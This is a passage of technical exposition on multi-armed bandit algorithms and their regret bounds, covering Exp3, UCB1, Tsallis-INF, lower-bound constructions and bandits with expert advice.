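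Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, make this precise by comparing the game with a neutral one in which every action pays 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2. In the neutral game the learner plays each action T/N times on average. Improving action i affects only what the learner sees when it plays i, and each such play provides about 2ε² units of information (relative entropy). By Pinsker's inequality, if the learner plays i about n times in the neutral game, improving i can raise the share of rounds it spends on i by at most about ε√n. Averaged over all actions, the learner therefore spends at most a share 1/N + ε√(T/N) of its rounds on the better action, and

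pseudo-regret ≥ εT · (1 − 1/N − ε√(T/N)).

The best ε is ½(1 − 1/N)√(N/T), which gives about ¼(1 − 1/N)²√(NT). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the bound as √(NT)/20.

In the coin-flipping proof, regret came only from the benchmark's luck. Under bandit feedback, the learner plays worse actions because it lacks information. With 1,000 actions, 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.158, the inequality implies pseudo-regret of at least 785. A learner that saw all payoffs could keep its pseudo-regret to at most about 100 on the same game by following the leader.

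### Estimating the payoffs that the learner did not see

Hedge needs a number for every action in every round. Let ℓ_t = 1 − u_t be the losses, and define the estimate

ℓ̃_t(i) = ℓ_t(i)/x_t(i) if the learner plays i, and 0 otherwise.

The learner plays i with probability x_t(i), so the estimate averages to ℓ_t(i). For example, an action with loss 0.5 and probability 0.1 gets an estimate of 5 in one round out of ten, on average, and 0 in the rest.

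Hedge with these estimates is the algorithm Exp3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002. The small-loss lemma for Hedge holds for any nonnegative losses, even estimates far above 1. Its second term is η/2 times the sum of x_t(i)ℓ̃_t(i)² over actions and rounds. The average of ℓ̃_t(i)² is ℓ_t(i)²/x_t(i), which may be huge, but multiplying by x_t(i) cancels the denominator. Each round therefore contributes at most N to the sum, compared with at most 1 under full information, and

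R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + ηNT/2.

The best η gives √(2NT ln N). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds this is 679, while Hedge's bound with full information is 107.

Exp3 needs no separate rule for exploration. An action that the learner doesn't play gets an estimated loss of 0, so its probability cannot fall until the learner tries it again. (The original version worked with payoffs and mixed in some uniformly random play, which later work showed to be unnecessary.)

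In 2009 Audibert and Bubeck removed the factor √(ln N) and so matched the lower bound up to a constant. Their algorithm amounts to FTRL with a different penalty, and one suitable choice is −2Σ_i √x(i), a form of Tsallis entropy. An inequality in Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, gives for this penalty

R_T ≤ 2√N/η + η Σ_t E[ Σ_i x_t(i)^(3/2) ℓ̃_t(i)² ].

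In expectation over the learner's draw, the inner sum is at most Σ_i √x_t(i), which is at most √N. With η = √(2/T), regret is at most 2√2·√(NT). The constant 2√2 is large enough that Exp3 has the better bound for up to 54 actions.

These bounds apply to average regret. In a single run, Exp3 can do much worse, because whenever the learner plays an unlikely action, that action's payoff estimate can become very large. A modified version, Exp3.P, keeps every probability above a minimum and adds a small bonus to the payoff estimates of rarely played actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most 5.15√(NT ln(N/δ)).

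The estimate also works for feedback between full information and bandit feedback. Mannor and Shamir studied the case where actions form a graph and playing one also reveals the payoffs of its neighbours. For example, a click on one advertisement might suggest interest in similar ones. Minimax regret is then of order √(αT) up to logarithmic factors, where α is the size of the largest set of actions in which no two are neighbours. α is 1 under full information and N under bandit feedback.

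### With a gap, exploration never stops

When payoffs are independent draws with a gap Δ, a learner with full information keeps its regret at order (ln N)/Δ however long it plays, because it still sees the payoffs of actions it has stopped playing. A bandit learner sees an action's payoff only by playing it, so each further observation of a worse action adds to its regret.

Seldin illustrates the effect on regret with two actions and a learner that knows both Δ and T. The learner first alternates between the actions, then commits to the one that did better. Committing to the wrong one adds ΔT to the regret, so the probability of that mistake must be of order 1/T, which takes on the order of (ln T)/Δ² rounds of exploration. With the best split between exploration and commitment, regret is at most (2 ln(TΔ²) + 2)/Δ. For Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the learner explores for 1,842 rounds and the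 bound is 112.

The algorithm UCB1 needs neither Δ nor T. In each round it plays the action with the highest value of

average observed payoff + √(3 ln t / (2n)),

where n counts how often it has played that action. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows slowly while the learner neglects an action, so every action eventually gets another try. Once the learner has played an action with gap Δ_i about 6(ln T)/Δ_i² times, its bonus is at most Δ_i/2, and it can win again only if some average is off by more than its bonus. That happens in only a few rounds on average, and pseudo-regret is at most

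6 Σ_i (ln T)/Δ_i

plus a constant, where the sum runs over the inferior actions.

Lai and Robbins had already proved in 1985 that logarithmic regret is unavoidable. Suppose the best action pays 1 with probability 0.5, another does so with probability 0.4, and the learner gives up on the second action after n plays. If the second action instead paid with probability slightly above 0.5, the same n observations could still occur, but with a probability lower by a factor of about exp(−kn), where k ≈ 0.020 is the relative entropy between the two payoff distributions. The learner would then give up on the best action and lose an amount proportional to T, so its expected loss from this mistake is roughly proportional to T exp(−kn). To keep that loss small, n must be at least about (ln T)/k.

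In the first world each of those plays adds 0.1 to regret, so regret is at least about 5 ln T in long games, and this lower bound grows by about 11 whenever the number of rounds grows tenfold. The theorem applies to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every such world. This condition is needed because a learner who always plays one action has no regret if that action is the best.

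### Small losses, low variation and two impossibility results

Some bounds for easy adversarial payoffs still hold for a bandit learner, but with an extra dependence on N. If the best action has total loss L*, the learner can achieve regret of order √(L* N ln N) plus N ln(NT). *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) proves that regret of order √(L* N) is unavoidable. The proof uses the adversary with one better action, but every action suffers a loss with probability near L*/T instead of near 1/2.

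When payoffs stay near their mean, Hazan and Kale's bandit algorithm has regret of order N²√(VAR_T ln T), apart from lower-order terms. It estimates the mean from a small random sample of past observations. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved a lower bound of order √VAR_T and suspected that the factor N² came from the analysis, not from the problem.

Two other kinds of easy payoffs no longer guarantee lower regret. With full information, regret shrinks in proportion to the largest difference between two actions' payoffs in the same round, and it is at most of order ln N if one action is best in every round. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore show that under bandit feedback, regret can still be of order √(NT) in both cases.

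Their adversary draws one normally distributed number Z_t per round and assigns it as the loss of almost every action. One known action gets Z_t − Δ, and a secret one may get Z_t − 2Δ, with Δ of order √(N/T) and all losses clipped to [0,1]. A learner that sees all the losses can identify the best action after one round, because the noise is the same for every action. The bandit learner sees only one loss per round and cannot tell whether it is low because of the action or because of Z_t. It must average out the noise separately for each action, just as it would with independent coins.

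### One algorithm for random and adversarial payoffs

UCB1 can have linear regret on fixed sequences that don't look like random draws, while Exp3's guarantee is of order √T even with a large gap. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) presented SAO, the first algorithm that is nearly optimal for both random and adversarial payoffs. SAO starts by assuming that payoffs are random, keeps testing this assumption, and switches permanently to an algorithm for adversarial payoffs if a test fails.

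Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, improved the rates. They also showed that no algorithm with pseudo-regret of order log T on random payoffs can have expected regret of order √T against adaptive adversaries, even up to logarithmic factors. Pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal against an oblivious adversary, but they can differ against an adaptive one, which can make different actions best in different runs.

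A rough explanation is that a learner with logarithmic regret rarely tries an inferior action, perhaps only a few times between rounds T/2 and T. If the adversary makes that action much better in the second half, the learner may well not notice. On a fixed sequence, the runs in which it notices early can make up for those in which it doesn't, because it then earns more than any fixed action. An adaptive adversary can detect that the learner has noticed and take the gain away.

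Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, showed that nothing prevents optimal pseudo-regret in both regimes. Their algorithm is FTRL with the square-root penalty and a learning rate η_t of order 1/√t. It needs no tests, no switch and no knowledge of T. If L̃(i) is the total estimated loss of action i, its probability is

x_t(i) = 1/(η_t L̃(i) + c)²,

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action that trails by Δt thus has a probability of about 1/(Δ²t), which adds up to about (ln T)/Δ² plays over the game. This is the order that Lai and Robbins's theorem demands. Under Hedge, the probability would fall exponentially with the lead.

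The proof starts from a bound on regret by a constant b times the sum of √(x_t(i)/t) over all rounds and all actions except the best, apart from smaller terms. Since the square roots of N probabilities add up to at most √N, the sum is at most 2√(NT), whatever the payoffs. If they are random with gaps Δ_i, each term also satisfies

b√(x_t(i)/t) ≤ ½Δ_i x_t(i) + b²/(2Δ_i t).

The first terms on the right add up to half the pseudo-regret. Moving them to the left-hand side leaves a bound of b² Σ_i (1 + ln T)/Δ_i. The argument still works with corruption, but a corruption level of C adds a term of order √(C Σ_i (ln T)/Δ_i).

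| Algorithm | Random payoffs | Adversarial payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| SAO, 2012 | (N/Δ) · log²T · log N | √(NT) · log^(3/2)T · log N |
| Auer and Chiang, 2016 | Σ_i (log T)/Δ_i | √(NT log T) |
| Tsallis-INF, 2018 | Σ_i (log T)/Δ_i | √(NT) |

In simulations with random losses averaging near 0.5, a version of Tsallis-INF with less noisy estimates clearly beat UCB1 and Exp3. It came close to Thompson sampling, which plays each action with its current probability of being best. Zimmert and Seldin then let the average losses change over time but kept the gaps between them fixed. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

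### Bandits with expert advice

The learner may also want to compete with M experts, each of which recommends one of the N actions in every round. An expert could be a rule that picks a news article based on what a site knows about the reader. Running Exp3 with the experts as its actions gives a regret bound of √(2MT ln M). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is 11,754, which exceeds the largest possible regret. But the learner can use the payoff of one action to evaluate every expert that recommended it. Exp4 does this and has a bound of √(2NT ln M), or 1,175 with ten actions.

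Kale improved the order to √(NT ln(M/N)) in 2014, for M well above N. The best lower bound at the time was smaller, and after 2016 the two still differed by a factor of up to √(ln N). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for learners who must choose an expert before seeing any advice. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, then proved it for all learners when M is at least 2N. The minimax rate is therefore

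√(NT ln(M/N)).

The adversary groups the actions into about N/2 pairs and gives each pair its own batch of about 2M/N experts, who recommend only those two actions. In every round, exactly one action in each pair pays 1. One secret expert recommends the paying action with probability 1/2 + ε, and the rest guess at random. Playing either action in a pair reveals both payoffs, so the learner has full information within that pair's batch and needs about ln(M/N)/ε² rounds to find out whether the batch contains the secret expert. It gets no information about the other batches in those rounds, so the whole search takes about N ln(M/N)/ε² rounds. Setting this equal to T gives ε, and regret of order εT is the stated rate.

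The learner sees all the advice before it chooses a pair, so it might use the advice to pick especially informative rounds. To prevent this, the adversary repeats a batch's advice until the learner plays one of that batch's actions, which makes the adversary adaptive. Chase and colleagues conjecture that an oblivious adversary can force the same regret.

Experts who mostly agree are easier to compete with. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace N in the upper bound with a measure of how much the experts' recommendations differ, averaged over the rounds. When all experts give the same advice, this measure is zero and regret is at most of order ln M.
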